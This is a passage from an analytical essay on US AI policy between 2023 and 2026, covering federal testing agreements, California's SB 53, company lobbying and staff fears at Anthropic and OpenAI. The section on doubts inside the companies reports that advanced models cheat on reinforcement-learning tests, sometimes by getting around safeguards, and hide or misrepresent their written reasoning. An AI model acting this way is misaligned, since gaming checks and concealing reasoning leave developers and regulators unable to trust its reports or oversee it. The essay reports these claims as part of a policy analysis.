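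Protection against algorithmic discrimination, one part of the 2023 agreement, did disappear from federal policy. Wang had described "safety" in Biden's order as broad enough to include civil rights and jobs along with biosecurity. The new administration kept the concern about weapons and hacking but treated rules against such discrimination as a source of bias. People who had supported the order because they worried about discrimination lost more in 2025 than those who feared catastrophe.

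### Doubts inside the companies

By late 2026 the disagreement also divided the developers' own employees. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe that these can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

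The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on them, sometimes by getting around safeguards. The second is that developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden that reasoning or produced a misleading version. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit first.

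The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show what share of two large workforces "many" represents. But senior people have made similar statements in public. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and Altman promoted a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

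Staff are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, which would weaken rules that depend on release. If developers never released their strongest models, they would publish no release reports on them under SB 53, and California would depend on the developers' confidential summaries. Federal testers would have a similar problem, because their agreements focus on examining models before and after release.

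### Why the arrangement changed

Compulsory reporting ended when the presidency changed in January 2025, but voluntary testing later expanded. CAISI had testing agreements with two companies under Biden and with five by May 2026 under Trump, whose vice president had mocked safety worries while in Paris. The administration returned to the partnership mostly because it was alarmed by what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to computer networks. A friendly president seems to have mattered for imposing requirements on companies, but rather little for voluntary tests that officials wanted for their own reasons.

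A stronger argument is that commercial interest would have ended the partnership anyway. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 before the 2024 election, while Biden was still president. Goldman reported that by the summer of 2024 half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, and that by May 2025 nearly a fifth of the company worked in sales. In that position, OpenAI had more to lose from a delayed product than it did in early 2023.

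But Anthropic was under the same pressure and moved the other way on legislation, even as it weakened its own promise to pause. OpenAI changed course again in 2026, when it backed compulsory audits in Illinois and proposed them nationwide. Its reasons could again have been commercial, since one federal law is cheaper to comply with than several state laws. If commercial interest can explain opposing SB 1047, supporting SB 53 and backing the Illinois audits, it does not predict much. It better explains why OpenAI asked for preemption in both 2025 and 2026, even as its other positions changed.

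The evidence best fits a shift in AI governance to the states and to national security. States wrote frameworks, disclosure and audits into law, while testing became a security matter for CAISI and the National Security Agency. The partners did not all move together. Researchers and campaigners have had most of their success in statehouses, while the federal tests mainly involve developers and security officials.

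Biden's order had put both the reporting duties and the testing under the federal government. Now California can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework but has no testing centre, and the federal centre that tests the models has stopped publishing its results. A state official who doubts a developer's account of a model has no federal result to check it against.
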